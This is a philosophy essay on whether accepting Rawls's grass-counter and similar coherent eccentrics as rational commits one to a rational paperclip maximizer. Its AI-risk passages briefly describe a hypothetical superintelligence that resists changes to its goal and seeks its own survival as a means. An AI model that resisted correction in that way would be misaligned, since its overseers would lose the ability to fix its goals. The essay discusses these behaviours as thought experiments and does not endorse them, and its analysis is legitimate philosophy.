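# Whether accepting coherent human eccentrics as rational commits one to a rational paperclip maximizer

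## Who are the coherent eccentrics, and what is the paperclip maximizer?

The philosophy of practical rationality asks when agents want and act as reason requires. One of its oldest disputes is whether an aim can itself be a mistake of reason, or whether such mistakes come only from false beliefs and badly chosen means. Philosophers argue the point using imagined people who have bizarre aims but otherwise think coherently. A newer example, from 2003, is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined artificial agent whose only final end is that there be as many paperclips as possible.

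A final end is something an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means to anything else. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) illustrates this with the paperclip maximizer. The machine might set out to mine a lot of ore, but only because ore yields raw material for paperclips, which it makes for no further purpose.

A coherent eccentric is an imagined agent who has a bizarre final end and whose attitudes are consistent, fully informed and stable under reflection. Most of the famous examples do not fully meet this description. Their inventors created them for different purposes and gave them different features.

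### The human cases

The oldest of them comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he wrote that it is "not contrary to reason" to prefer the end of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. He said the same of choosing his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest uneasiness, and of preferring what he admits is his lesser good to his greater.

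Hume argues that a passion such as anger is a state a person is in, like thirst or height. It does not represent anything, so it cannot be true or false; only judgments can. A passion can therefore be called unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Even then, strictly, the fault lies in the judgment. So Hume assumes only that the man with the finger has no false belief behind his preference and chooses adequate means. He does not add that the man has reflected, or that the preference fits with the rest of what he wants. He also stops short of calling the preference reasonable, saying only that the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn" it.

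The best-known harmless case comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971 and later revised, Rawls (1999) imagines an intelligent man who lives by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee, and whose only pleasure is to count blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. Rawls expects that readers may suspect the man is neurotic, took a dislike to human company early in life and counts grass to avoid people. The counting would then be a means, not a final end. Rawls rules this out by stipulating that the man's nature is to enjoy this activity and no other, and that no feasible treatment would change him.

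Rawls proposed, as a law of psychology, that people enjoy exercising their developed abilities, and enjoy it more the more complex the exercise, so someone who can play both chess and checkers will generally prefer chess. He uses the grass-counter only to show that his definition of a person's good would hold even if this law failed. Information and coherence enter through that definition, which makes a person's good depend on the plan of life he would choose after careful deliberation, with the future accurately foreseen and vividly imagined. Rawls does not describe the man actually deliberating this way.

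The Oxford moral philosopher Philippa Foot described her hand-clasper in "Moral Beliefs" (1959) as part of a different argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), he believes he has a duty to clasp his hands three times an hour, and he praises other people for doing it. Foot does not say that he is especially well informed or that his attitudes have been tested for consistency. She was attacking the view that the speaker's attitude makes a judgment moral, whatever the judgment is about. She replied that nobody can regard the clasping as morally good without some background connecting it to human good or harm. She made a parallel point about pride, which makes no sense as a response to laying one hand over the other three times in an hour unless, for instance, the person is recovering from a stroke.

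This makes the hand-clasper an awkward member of the group. Foot doubts whether "he thinks it is his duty" could be a true description of him, and that doubt arises before any question about how well he reasons. To make him a coherent eccentric, we have to suppose instead that he simply wants to clasp his hands for its own sake, and that he is fully informed and consistent.

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard had defended the idea that anyone who seeks a consistent policy for acting in the world is thereby ethical. According to Petersen, Allan Gibbard replied in 1999 that there could seemingly be a thoroughly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximize the suffering in the world. This Caligula, named after the Roman emperor remembered for cruelty, has to want suffering for its own sake, since a tyrant who tortures people to stay in power has an ordinary goal. His cruelty also can't rest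 on a false belief, such as that his victims feel nothing, because then learning the truth could change what he wants.

In a passage of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that Petersen quotes, Derek Parfit describes a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about any that fall on a future Tuesday. Without holding any false belief, he would choose a painful operation on a Tuesday over a much less painful one on the Wednesday.

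These people differ in whom they hurt. The grass-counter and the hand-clasper hurt nobody. Caligula is disastrous for everyone else. So is Hume's man with the finger, who has nothing against other people but would rather lose the world than be scratched, and would presumably die with it. Parfit's man harms himself, as do Hume's other two characters, the one who ruins himself for a stranger's comfort and the one who chooses his own lesser good. These differences matter because readers may be reacting to Caligula's wickedness or to the imprudence of the Tuesday operation, and whether either man has made an error of reason is a separate question. The harmless cases come closest to isolating the strangeness of the goal, though even there readers can confuse pity for a wasted life with a judgment about rationality.

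### The machine

The paperclip maximizer comes from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns readers not to expect humanlike motives from artificial minds. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom thought it perfectly possible for a superintelligence to have a sole goal that was "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and to fight any attempt to change it. The same passage describes a benign superintelligence that wants only to serve humanity and has no wish to be free. Later in the paper, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a mistake in designing a superintelligence's goal system, and the machine converts first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

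Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, discusses the paperclip maximizer alongside an artificial intelligence whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and another whose only goal is to keep calculating digits of pi. The sand-counter closely resembles Rawls's grass-counter, except that it is not human. Bostrom also changed the paperclip maximizer's goal from manufacturing paperclips to maximizing the number of paperclips in its future light cone, the region of space and time that its actions could affect. The definition used here follows the later wording, under which it does not matter who makes the paperclips.

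All three machines illustrate Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. He framed the thesis in terms of intelligence to avoid making a claim about rationality. He added that simple goals like these would be easier to build into a machine than a humanlike set of values.

To help readers picture a paperclip maximizer that isn't a lunatic, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks them in *Orthogonality Thesis* to suppose that aliens credibly promised a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. They would estimate how many paperclips each course of action leads to and look for one with a high number, and they would remember to harvest food and eat along the way. The paperclip maximizer works through the same questions without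 being paid. A sufficiently intelligent one would not rewrite itself to care about the welfare of sapient life instead, because it ranks its options by paperclips and its rewritten self would make fewer of them.

A coherent eccentric's goal is stable in the sense that he has thought it over and still has it, whereas a machine might resist changes to its goal without ever having examined it. A fair comparison has to grant the machine both kinds of stability, along with full information.

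The paperclip maximizer example also depends on the assumption that the machine's end is definite. Petersen asks whether staples would count as paperclips, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that could never hold paper because the machine has already turned all the paper and all the people into clips. He observes that the machine is considerably less threatening if a paperclip must have some chance of being useful. To ask whether the machine is rational, we need only assume that there is some answer to what counts as a paperclip.

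In Bostrom's story, programmers set the machine's goal. A machine could just as well get its goal from training, in which a learning system adjusts its internal settings in response to examples or feedback. The definition of the paperclip maximizer doesn't specify where the goal comes from.

The paperclip maximizer resembles Hume's man with the finger more than Caligula in the damage it does, because it bears nobody any malice and people are just in the way or made of useful material. Its goal is trivial, like that of Rawls's grass-counter. Because it combines this damage with a trivial goal, horror at what it would do can easily colour a judgment about whether it reasons badly, so the sand-counter, with only one island to get through, is a better match for the grass-counter.

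### What might be wrong with them

Structural rationality is consistency among an agent's beliefs, intentions and preferences, including taking the means to its ends. *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* (2023) gives an example. You intend to officiate at a friend's wedding and believe you can do so only if the Universal Life Church ordains you, but you have no intention of getting ordained. Structural rationality requires you to change at least one of these attitudes, but it doesn't determine which one, or whether officiating at weddings is worthwhile.

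The paper also proposes a general test. A set of attitudes is coherent if there is a logically possible world in which the agent has exactly those attitudes, the beliefs are all true, and the intentions are all carried out. The wedding case fails because in any world where you officiate and your belief about what it takes is true, you do intend to get ordained. A paperclip maximizer would fail in the same way if it intended to make more paperclips, believed that it could not do so without intending to get steel, and had no such intention. If it does intend to get the steel, that fault disappears. The grass-counter also passes the test. An end could fail by its content alone if it were impossible to achieve, like Yudkowsky's example of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, but counting grass and making paperclips are both possible. The philosopher John Broome, however,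 suspects that people may have to rely on intuition about particular combinations of attitudes instead of a general test.

Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons there are, including reasons to have some final ends and not others. A father might see his child in pain, be able to stop it without giving anything up, and have no inclination to. His attitudes may be perfectly coherent. But if he has a reason to help, he is failing to respond to it, which is a failure of substantive rationality.

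Subjectivists and objectivists disagree about whether he has such a reason. Subjectivism is the view that an agent's reasons depend on its own desires or values, usually as corrected by information and reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this kind of dependence when it uses the example of an air ticket to New York to explain Kant's hypothetical imperatives. Whether you ought to buy the ticket typically depends on whether you intend to go, and if you give up the trip, the "ought" no longer applies. Objectivism is the view that some reasons hold whatever the agent desires or values. An objectivist can agree about the ticket and still think that a child has a reason not to lie, even when lying would get the child exactly what it wants.

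An objectivist need not think every eccentric is mistaken. By 1972 Foot held that self-interest gives everyone reasons regardless of what they desire, while morality gives reasons only to people who have the relevant desires, such as a desire for the welfare of others. She was an objectivist by the definition above, but she wrote that the man who rejects morality "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency." On a view like hers, Parfit's man is mistaken, but Caligula may not be, provided his cruelty doesn't harm his own interests.

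Subjectivists usually build in idealization, which means imagining an agent's desires corrected by full information, vivid acquaintance and coherent reflection. Hume gives a simple example of how information can correct a desire. He longs for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, and the longing stops when someone convinces him that it is not. A coherent eccentric is someone who would keep their end even after idealization.

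Some philosophers suspect that no such person is possible, because enough correction, or idealization, would lead all agents to share some desires. This claim is called convergence. Applied to the machine, it would support the prediction, which Yudkowsky rejects, that an AI built to make paperclips would think about its goal, find it stupid and pursue the good of all sapient life instead. Bostrom's "instrumental convergence" is a different claim, that agents with very different final ends will tend to want the same means, such as their own survival. This could be true even if their final ends never became more alike.

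The argument from the human cases to the machine needs the parity premise that no difference between the human eccentric and the paperclip maximizer bears on whether each is rational. Anyone who accepts this premise has to judge the grass-counter and an equally coherent, informed and reflective paperclip maximizer alike, either both rational or both irrational. A person who wants to judge them differently has to name a relevant difference, which might lie in the man's human psychology or in how the machine acquired its goal.

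## What does accepting a human eccentric concede?

Someone who says that Rawls's grass-counter makes no mistake of reason seems to have said something about the paperclip maximizer as well. The argument from the man to the machine has four steps:

1. The informed, coherent human eccentric is not irrational.
2. Only his coherence and his information make this so, not what he wants or what he is.
3. A paperclip maximizer can be as coherent and as well informed as he is.
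4. So the paperclip maximizer is not irrational.

Steps 1 and 3 do not by themselves entail step 4. The fact that a particular sober, attentive adult can legally drive to work doesn't mean that an equally sober and attentive ten-year-old can, because driving also requires a licence. Rationality might likewise require something besides coherence and information. Every human eccentric might meet this further requirement, so that no one thinks to mention it, while the machine does not. Steps 1 and 3 would then be true and step 4 false.

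The parity premise, that no difference between the man and the machine bears on whether each is rational, closes the gap. Step 2 is one way to reach this premise, because if coherence and information settle whether an agent is irrational, and the man and the machine are equally coherent and informed, their other differences can't matter. But someone can accept the parity premise and reject step 2. A philosopher might think that the man escapes criticism partly because he values counting grass, and that the maximizer values paperclips in the same way. She also reaches step 4, but she would have to withdraw it if she learned that the machine values nothing.

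How much someone concedes by accepting step 1 therefore depends on why they accept it. Hume's reason was that a passion does not represent anything and so cannot be mistaken. That applies to any passion in any creature, so anyone who excuses the grass-counter on Hume's grounds has also accepted step 2. Someone who excuses him because he is enjoying himself has not accepted step 2, since a paperclip maximizer need not enjoy anything. Accepting one eccentric also does not commit anyone to accepting the others. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to the philosopher Sharon Street, argues that Parfit's man is irrational if his Tuesday pains feel exactly like his other pains. A reader can agree and still think the grass-counter is making no mistake.

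Step 3 is the easiest to grant. Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, describes a result from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. If an agent's policies for choosing meet certain consistency conditions, the agent acts as if it had a degree of confidence p(o) in each possible outcome o and a number v(o) for how good that outcome is, and always chose the option with the highest expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of p(o) × v(o) over all outcomes. The conditions don't determine what v measures. Gibbard points out that it need not be pleasure and could just as well be the number of paperclips.

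People often fall short of this standard. Gibbard gives an example from Richard Zeckhauser, in which you have to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber pistol and can pay to remove one bullet. Most people would pay less if the pistol held four bullets than if it held one, but according to orthodox decision theory they should pay more.

A paperclip maximizer would get this right. Suppose it will make N paperclips if it survives and none if it doesn't, and gives up paperclips only from those it makes afterwards. Removing the only bullet raises its chance of survival from 5/6 to 1, so it would give up at most N/6 paperclips for that. Removing one of four bullets raises the chance from 1/3 to 1/2. The most it would give up for that, x, satisfies ½(N − x) = ⅓N, so x = N/3, twice as much. Gibbard sides with the orthodox theory, though he warns that experts still dispute whether all its conditions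 are demands of reason. If some are not, coherence is easier to achieve than the theory implies, for both humans and the machine.

### Five things "he is rational" may mean

Step 1 is less definite than it looks, because "he is rational" can express at least five concessions about an eccentric:

- He is not incoherent.
- He has reason to pursue his end.
- He ought, all things considered, to pursue it.
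- The end is good for him.
- Other people have reason to help him.

One can make some of these concessions without the others. Hume excused the man with the scratched finger without granting that he has a reason for his preference. A person can also have a reason to do what he ought not to do. Stephen Finlay (2006), in *The Reasons That Matter*, imagines that he can get to Scotland by the High Road or the Low Road, and that the Low Road is faster, safer and better in every other relevant way. The fact that the High Road goes to Scotland is a reason to take it, but he ought to take the Low Road.

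### Who concedes what

Rawls concedes that counting grass is good for the grass-counter. He defines a person's good by the plan of life that the person would choose after careful deliberation and that is consistent with the principles of rational choice. The person's rational aims are those the plan encourages and provides for. So by Rawls's definition the man's aim of counting grass is rational, whereas Hume would not call any passion rational.

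Rawls concedes this only after setting aside the possibility that the man is neurotic and assuming that nobody can feasibly change him. If he could be changed, the most rational plan for him might begin with treatment.

Rawls's concession also has a moral limit, because he treats the principles of right as a constraint on everyone's plans. He remarks that we can call someone a good assassin without approving of what assassins do, and that the concept of rationality is not by itself an adequate basis for the concept of right. Counting grass satisfies the constraint but a life spent torturing people would not, so Rawls can accept the grass-counter's plan without permitting Caligula's.

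In *Internal and External Reasons* (1980), the philosopher Bernard Williams denied that there are external reasons, meaning reasons that apply to a person regardless of what motivates them. As Finlay states the view, a person has a reason to do something only if doing it might help satisfy one of their existing motivations. Wilson's *Internal Reasons and the Limits of Philosophy* (2016) describes a person's set of motivations as "extendible", which leaves room for motivations the person does not yet have.

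Read strictly, the "only if" states a condition without which a person has no reason. A Caligula who cares nothing for his victims, and who would gain nothing by mercy, therefore has no reason to spare them. To conclude that he has a reason to torture them, we must add that a motivation is also enough to give someone a reason. Finlay thinks Williams's view does imply this, and so implies that anyone with a suitably evil desire has a reason to act wickedly.

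Finlay objects that people don't talk this way. Jill may well admit that she has a strong urge to ram the car that just cut her off, but deny that she has any reason to do it. Williams and his allies answer that everyday talk of reasons is often false, and that we are confused or bluffing when we tell a callous man he has a reason to be kind.

Finlay's own position lies between the two camps. He holds that a reason is a fact that explains why something would be good in relation to some end, and that any end will do. Whether the reason matters to a particular person is a separate question that depends on what that person cares about. On this account, the fact that a steel mill is for sale is a reason to buy it in relation to the end of having more paperclips, even if nobody has that end. It is therefore easy to grant that there are reasons to make paperclips, but one would still have to show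 that the machine cares about something, so that those reasons matter to it.

If the machine does care about paperclips, it is a simpler case than a person. A human torturer may also love his sister or fear death, and these motives may outweigh his cruelty. The maximizer has only one final end, so no other concern could outweigh its reason to make paperclips. A subjectivist who grants that it has this reason can hardly deny that it ought, all things considered, to act on it.

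Gibbard shows how to concede much less than that. The coherent Caligula is his example, from *Morality as consistency in living* (1999). In the later lectures, he compares judgments about what someone ought to do with plans. Thinking about what I ought to do is thinking about what to do, and I can plan for situations I will never be in. Gibbard's examples include a plan for what to prefer if one were Brutus on the Ides of March, the day Brutus helped to kill Julius Caesar.

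If I say that Caligula ought not to torture anyone, I am roughly ruling out torture for the case of being Caligula. I can do this without finding him inconsistent. He does the opposite, also without inconsistency, and we disagree. Gibbard says that his theory leaves room for any coherent answer to questions of right and wrong, so he has to concede only that Caligula is coherent.

Gibbard also distinguishes between what a person ought to do and what it is okay to do. Thinking that counting grass is okay for the grass-counter means ruling out a preference for any alternative for someone in his place. Thinking that he ought to count it means also thinking that it would not be okay for him to do anything else. Many people who call him rational probably mean only that counting grass is okay for him.

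Caligula's being fully informed makes no difference. Gibbard suggests that ideal conditions for judgment might include full information vividly taken in and a dispassionate frame of mind, but to call conditions ideal is to plan to trust the judgments people make in them. I may trust what I would conclude under such conditions and not what Caligula would. Likewise, I can agree that the paperclip maximizer is as coherent as an agent could be and still plan to switch myself off if I were that machine.

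Street concedes the most. She defends Humean constructivism, the view that an agent's own evaluative standpoint determines what reasons the agent has, and that no particular value belongs to every possible standpoint. Barros (2019), who defends this view in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, reports that Street accepts that a coherent Caligula could be justified in what he does. If torture fits with everything else he values, he has reason to torture, and no reasons outside his standpoint count against it. Barros contrasts her with Korsgaard, who also bases reasons on agents' standpoints but denies that such a Caligula is possible.

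Street softens the conclusion. According to *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a summary of one of her papers, she thinks hardly any real person could meet the conditions, since all of Caligula's beliefs and values would have to be in perfect harmony. She adds that his reason to torture gives the rest of us no reason to join in, and that we may condemn and stop him.

In *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, Hopster (2017) thinks Street compromised on the objectivity of morality, and proposes that constructivists can recover some of it through judgments that do not vary across standpoints. But there will be fewer such judgments if we admit stranger standpoints, and a paperclip maximizer's would be about as strange as any.

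On Street's account, the machine must have a standpoint to have reasons. As Sankaran (2014) explains in *Two Essays on Constructivism*, Street holds that an agent's own judgments about its reasons set the standard for what reasons it has, but that not everything that looks like such a judgment is one. If someone says she has conclusive reason to do something, but also says, in full awareness, that she has no reason at all to take what she recognizes as the necessary means, Street would say she is not really judging that she has a reason.

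An agent can also have reasons it doesn't know about. If a maximizer judged that it had conclusive reason to make more paperclips, and could do so only by mining an iron deposit it had never heard of, it would have a reason to mine the deposit. But a device that produces paperclips without judging that anything counts in favour of them has no reasons of this kind. The parity premise may therefore depend on whether judging or valuing requires a mind like ours.

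The table below takes the paperclip maximizer through the five concessions, assuming throughout that it is coherent and fully informed.

| Concession | What else the machine needs | Does it hold of the paperclip maximizer? |
|---|---|---|
| It is not incoherent | Attitudes that could fit together or clash (a stone is not incoherent either, but only because it has none) | Yes |
| It has reason to pursue its end | For a subjectivist, that it desires or values paperclips; for an objectivist, usually that paperclips are worth wanting | Yes for a subjectivist, if it desires or values them |
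| It ought, all things considered, to pursue its end | No stronger reason to do something else | Yes for the same subjectivist, as it has no other final end; someone who treats "ought" as a plan can still say no |
| The end is good for it | A welfare, meaning that its life can go well or badly for it | Not unless we add something to the example |
| Others have reason to help it | Helpers who care about it or who gain by helping | Not from subjectivism alone |

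### Could paperclips be good for the machine?

Taken literally, Rawls's definition of a person's good might seem to imply that paperclips could be good for a paperclip maximizer. The machine has a plan that is consistent with the principles of rational choice, and it would choose that plan again with full information. Rawls wrote the definition for persons, but he is willing to use the word "good" more widely. He thinks that when we say a plant has good roots, we take the plant's point of view, though he admits that there is something artificial about doing so.

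The paperclip maximizer's goal, unlike the grass-counter's, has nothing to do with the agent who holds it. The grass-counter wants to do the counting himself, and he gets nothing out of it if a stranger counts the lawn while he is asleep. The maximizer's goal is achieved just as well if a rival makes the paperclips in another galaxy and the maximizer never finds out. If the only metal left within reach were in its own circuits, and melting them down would yield another 3,000 paperclips, it would do so because that gives the highest total. But it is hard to believe that being melted down would be good for it.

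The theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want has a similar problem with people. A woman who dies for a cause may get what she most wanted, but we would not usually say that dying was good for her. One common repair is to include only people's desires about their own lives. The grass-counter's desire to count grass would still be included. The maximizer has no final desires about its own life, so under this restriction nothing would be good or bad for it except as a means.

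Other theories of welfare also fail to show that paperclips are good for the maximizer. If only pleasure is good for someone, the machine must be able to feel pleasure, which the definition of a paperclip maximizer doesn't include. We could imagine a machine that takes pleasure in every new paperclip. Its life could then go well, but only the pleasure would be good for it, and it would give up all its pleasure for one more paperclip. If things like knowledge and friendship are good for people whether they want them or not, the machine might benefit from learning metallurgy. But paperclips would be good for it only if they were also among those things, and nobody has a reason to include them.

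Rawls says that counting grass is good for the grass-counter. Someone can agree without accepting that paperclips are good for a paperclip maximizer, because the man enjoys counting and the counting is part of his own life.

### Does anyone else have reason to supply them?

For a subjectivist, the machine's desire for paperclips may give the machine a reason to make them. It gives you a reason to help only if helping would serve one of your own desires. You might want something in exchange, want to avoid a fight, or care about the machine. Likewise, the grass-counter's landlord has a reason to let him onto the lawn if she is fond of him or he pays her, and otherwise perhaps she has none.

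We could try to close this gap with the principle that whenever one agent has a reason to do something, everyone else has some reason not to interfere. It seems right that a park-keeper should not mow the square while the grass-counter is halfway through counting it. But together with Street's view, the principle would also give Caligula's victims some reason to hold still. And a subjectivist can't accept the principle, because it is supposed to bind people whatever they want.

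Many subjectivists want to help others, however, and some want to help everyone impartially. Whether this desire covers the paperclip maximizer depends on what they want for others. If they want others to have good lives, that desire gives them no reason to help a machine with no welfare. If the machine can feel delight, they have a reason to ensure that it does, whether or not there are any paperclips.

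Benevolent people may instead want others to get whatever those others would want on full reflection. For most people, most of the time, this is much the same as wanting them to have good lives. But the two desires differ completely for a paperclip maximizer, which would want paperclips after any amount of reflection. Someone who wants it to get what it would want on reflection does have a reason to supply some. A subjectivist with this desire can't excuse herself by saying that the machine's end is mistaken, because she doesn't think a coherent, informed end can be.

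But she has that reason because of what she wants, and subjectivism does not require her to want it. On reflection she may not. A box of paperclips costs very little, so she might happily send one, just as she might humour the grass-counter. But the machine would want the next box as much as the last, and it could make a million copies of itself, each with the same wish. If she gave every agent's wishes equal weight, she would soon owe the machines all her metal, and then everything her neighbours needed. If she finds she does not want to live like that, by her own theory she has no reason to, however rational she thinks the machines are.

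## Does the eccentric's human psychology make a difference?

Rawls's grass-counter is human, and people who accept him as rational may be relying on this without noticing. His human psychology may make his desire to count grass understandable to us, and it may help determine that counting is his final end. It also affects how he would change if he learned more. If any of this bears on whether he is rational, and the paperclip maximizer has nothing equivalent, the parity premise is false.

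### Can anyone just want paperclips?

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man who says he wants a saucer of mud, but not for anything. She thinks a listener who took him seriously would keep trying to find out what he saw in it. Perhaps the mud is a symbol, or is delightful in some way, or he wants a thing to call his own. According to Bond's *On Desiring the Desirable*, Anscombe held that a person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good", and that this aspect must really be one of the many forms of good. The man can be wrong about what the mud does. For example, he might want it to soothe his skin when it wouldn't. But soothing skin has to be a good thing for mud to do, or we can't make sense of his wanting it.

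The grass-counter passes this test easily. If asked what is good about counting grass, he can say he enjoys it, and it would be odd to then ask what the enjoyment is for. The paperclip maximizer can't give this answer unless we add enjoyment to the example. Nor can it say paperclips are useful, since it would want them even if there were no paper left. It can only repeat that it wants more of them, so by Anscombe's standard it doesn't yet want them in a way anyone could understand.

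This is a real difference between the two agents, but it comes from the man's enjoyment, not from his being human. A man who counted grass without enjoying it or seeing any good in it would have no better answer than the machine, and a machine that delighted in paperclips could answer as the grass-counter does.

Foot would not believe that anyone thought hand-clasping a duty without a background that connected it with human good or harm. We can ask for a similar background before we believe that someone wants to clasp his hands. People are usually easy to understand because we know many human practices that an odd action might belong to. The clasping could be a prayer or an exercise for arthritis. Ludwig Wittgenstein, in a remark that Browne uses as an epigraph, wrote that we see any action against "the whole hurly-burly of human actions".

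A coherent eccentric clasps his hands for its own sake, not as prayer or exercise. To get a pure example, philosophers have to remove most of the background that would normally make him intelligible. We still recognize the sort of creature he is, and many of us have been absorbed in something pointless ourselves. That makes it easier to sympathize with him, but it isn't clear that it makes him more rational. Intelligent animals that hibernated might be baffled that people want to stay awake all winter, but that wouldn't show that people are making a mistake.

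### Does a bare drive give any reason?

The philosopher Warren Quinn described a man in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio that he sees is off. The man sees nothing good in doing this. He isn't after music or news, and he doesn't even want to hear anything. Smithies and Weiss, who call him radioman in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, take his actions to be intentional. He will go into a room because he believes there are radios in it, but not if he believes that someone has wired them to explosives. Quinn concluded that the man's state may explain why he turns on a radio, but gives him no reason to do it, not even a weak one that better reasons could outweigh.

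A paperclip maximizer could be like radioman, but better at planning. Suppose radioman learns to pick locks, and later founds a company that puts a radio in every hospital room in the country and turns them all on. If he had no reason to turn on radios to begin with, becoming better at it doesn't give him one. Likewise, if a machine has only a disposition to make paperclips, greater intelligence won't give it a reason to make them.

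Radioman is human, so being human is not enough to give someone a reason to do what he is driven to do. He lacks something more specific, and philosophers disagree about what. Quinn thought he lacked the belief that turning on radios is good or leads to something good. Smithies and Weiss think he lacks the disposition to feel attracted to turning on radios, or to feel bad about leaving them off.

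Smithies and Weiss rely on the principle that a person has a reason that bears on whether it is rational to do something only if it would be rational for her to believe on reflection that she has one. When radioman reflects, he finds nothing to be said for turning on radios. He can discover his disposition only by watching what he does, and even then, having the disposition doesn't count in favour of acting on it. By contrast, a woman who feels attracted to turning on radios for its own sake can tell by introspection that she has the feeling, and the feeling presents turning them on in a positive light. Smithies and Weiss conclude that it gives her some reason to do so. They say the same about a man who feels a yen to drink a can of paint, although his reason not to make himself ill is normally much stronger.

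A machine might be able to learn that it is disposed to make paperclips by inspecting its own workings, rather than by watching what it does, as radioman does. But it would still learn only that it has the disposition, which no more gives the machine a reason to act than radioman's disposition gives him one.

Smithies and Weiss use the term "affective zombie" for a creature that has no feelings but has other states that motivate it just as feelings motivate us. If a paperclip maximizer were like this, on their view its drive would give it no reason to make paperclips. But they allow that people can have a reason to do something because they have reason to believe it is valuable. So a woman whose illness has left her without feelings may still have a reason to take her children to school. A maximizer without feelings would need evidence that paperclips are valuable, and it is hard to see what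 that could be.

Other philosophers accept that radioman has a desire. Pineda-Oliva, in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, argues that a desire is basically a disposition to bring about what one desires. Michael Smith also counts radioman's urge as a desire. A subjectivist who agrees, and who thinks that every desire gives a reason, has to say that radioman has some reason to turn on radios. She can add that this reason is very weak and that he has stronger reasons to do other things. She could then easily grant that the paperclip maximizer has a reason to make paperclips, and it has no stronger reason to do anything else.

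### What would it take for a machine to value paperclips?

Many subjectivists would instead reply that valuing something is more than being driven towards it. James Lenman holds that things are ultimately valuable because we, at our best, desire them, but by this he means evaluation that draws on a whole web of ideals, not "raw, brute desire". *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* describes a similar view of Elizabeth Anderson's, on which valuing something begins with favourable emotions, but these count as valuing only if standards govern how the person perceives, feels, deliberates and acts. Parents who love their children, for example, are proud when the children do well and alarmed when they are in danger.

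We can also be wrong about what we value. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, argues that what people seem to care about often differs from what they really care about. He describes a young hiker who jumps from rock to rock at the edge of a cliff and says he couldn't care less if he ends up in a wheelchair. The hiker may be mistaken about himself. It is harder to see how radioman could be mistaken in this way, because his aim is nothing more than his tendency to turn on radios.

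These accounts suggest what a machine would need to value paperclips. When it deliberated, it would have to count the prospect of more paperclips in favour of an action. If it noticed that it was making staples, it would have to be able to recognize this as a mistake. A fire in a warehouse full of paperclips would have to take over its attention, as a child's scream takes over a parent's. It might also discover that it had misjudged what it cared about, perhaps because it had been raising its production figures without making more paperclips.

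None of this requires a human body or childhood, and we can add it all to the paperclip maximizer without giving it a second final end. If valuing also requires feeling, we can stipulate that the machine has feelings, provided machines can have them. Someone who believes that valuing requires feeling and that no machine could feel anything has a good reason to reject the parity premise, but she should also deny that radioman values radios.

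Lenman's web of ideals is harder to give to a paperclip maximizer. A person who values honesty, kindness and good cooking can use each value to question the others. An agent with one final end has nothing to question it with, so perhaps it can't value anything in Lenman's sense. But a man who cared only about counting blades of grass would have no web of ideals either.

### How could anyone tell what the machine's end is?

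So far we have stipulated that the machine's final end is making paperclips. With an actual machine, something would have to make it true that this is its final end, rather than making staples or nothing at all. We usually find out what people want by interpreting what they say and do, and some philosophers think we can do this only if we assume that they are largely reasonable.

Donald Davidson asked how someone could understand a stranger whose language she didn't know. If the stranger makes the same sound whenever it rains, she will guess that he believes it is raining and that the sound means "it is raining." If she assumed that most of his beliefs were false, she could not begin to interpret him. Under Davidson's principle of charity, interpreters must take the other person to be mostly right by the interpreters' own standards. According to *Finding Value in Davidson* (2020), he thought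 they must apply an analogous principle to desires. Hurley (2020), in *Davidson's Debt to Anscombe*, argues that Davidson followed Anscombe in taking evaluative judgments to be part of what a desire is.

Davidson concluded that any creature with thoughts must share its leading values with us. He accepted that people can disagree about values, but thought we can make sense of their disagreements only against a background of agreement. If an interpreter can't explain a difference between herself and someone else, that is a sign she has misinterpreted them. So if she concluded that a machine wanted nothing but paperclips, she should suspect a mistake. If nobody could find a better interpretation, Davidson's view suggests that the machine would have no ends at all, so the question of whether its end was rational wouldn't arise.

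The grass-counter is much easier to interpret than the machine, since he presumably wants food and warm clothes and would prefer not to be in pain. But the machine also agrees with the interpreter about a great many things. It believes that steel is harder than butter and that seven and five make twelve. It wants a supply of electricity, and if someone locks a storeroom, it wants to know what is inside. These are ordinary things to want, although the machine wants them only as means, and for a different end from the interpreter's.

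Davidson's argument doesn't obviously require agreement about that too. He thought an interpreter works out what someone's attitudes are about by finding the common objects that cause them. Paperclips are common objects, so if the interpreter can see the machine reaching for them, she can tell what it is after without wanting paperclips herself.

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asks how these facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. His answer includes a principle of charity, which tells us to take Karl to believe and desire what he ought to by our own standards, while making allowances for the life he has led. Ideally, the same set of basic values would yield roughly Karl's desires when combined with his beliefs, and roughly our desires when combined with ours. Lewis asks only for an approximate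 match because training can change a person's basic values, as when someone learns to like raw eel.

Lewis also has a principle, which he calls rationalization, that the beliefs and desires we ascribe to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does. Given those beliefs and desires, what he does at any moment should have at least as high an expected value as anything else he could have done.

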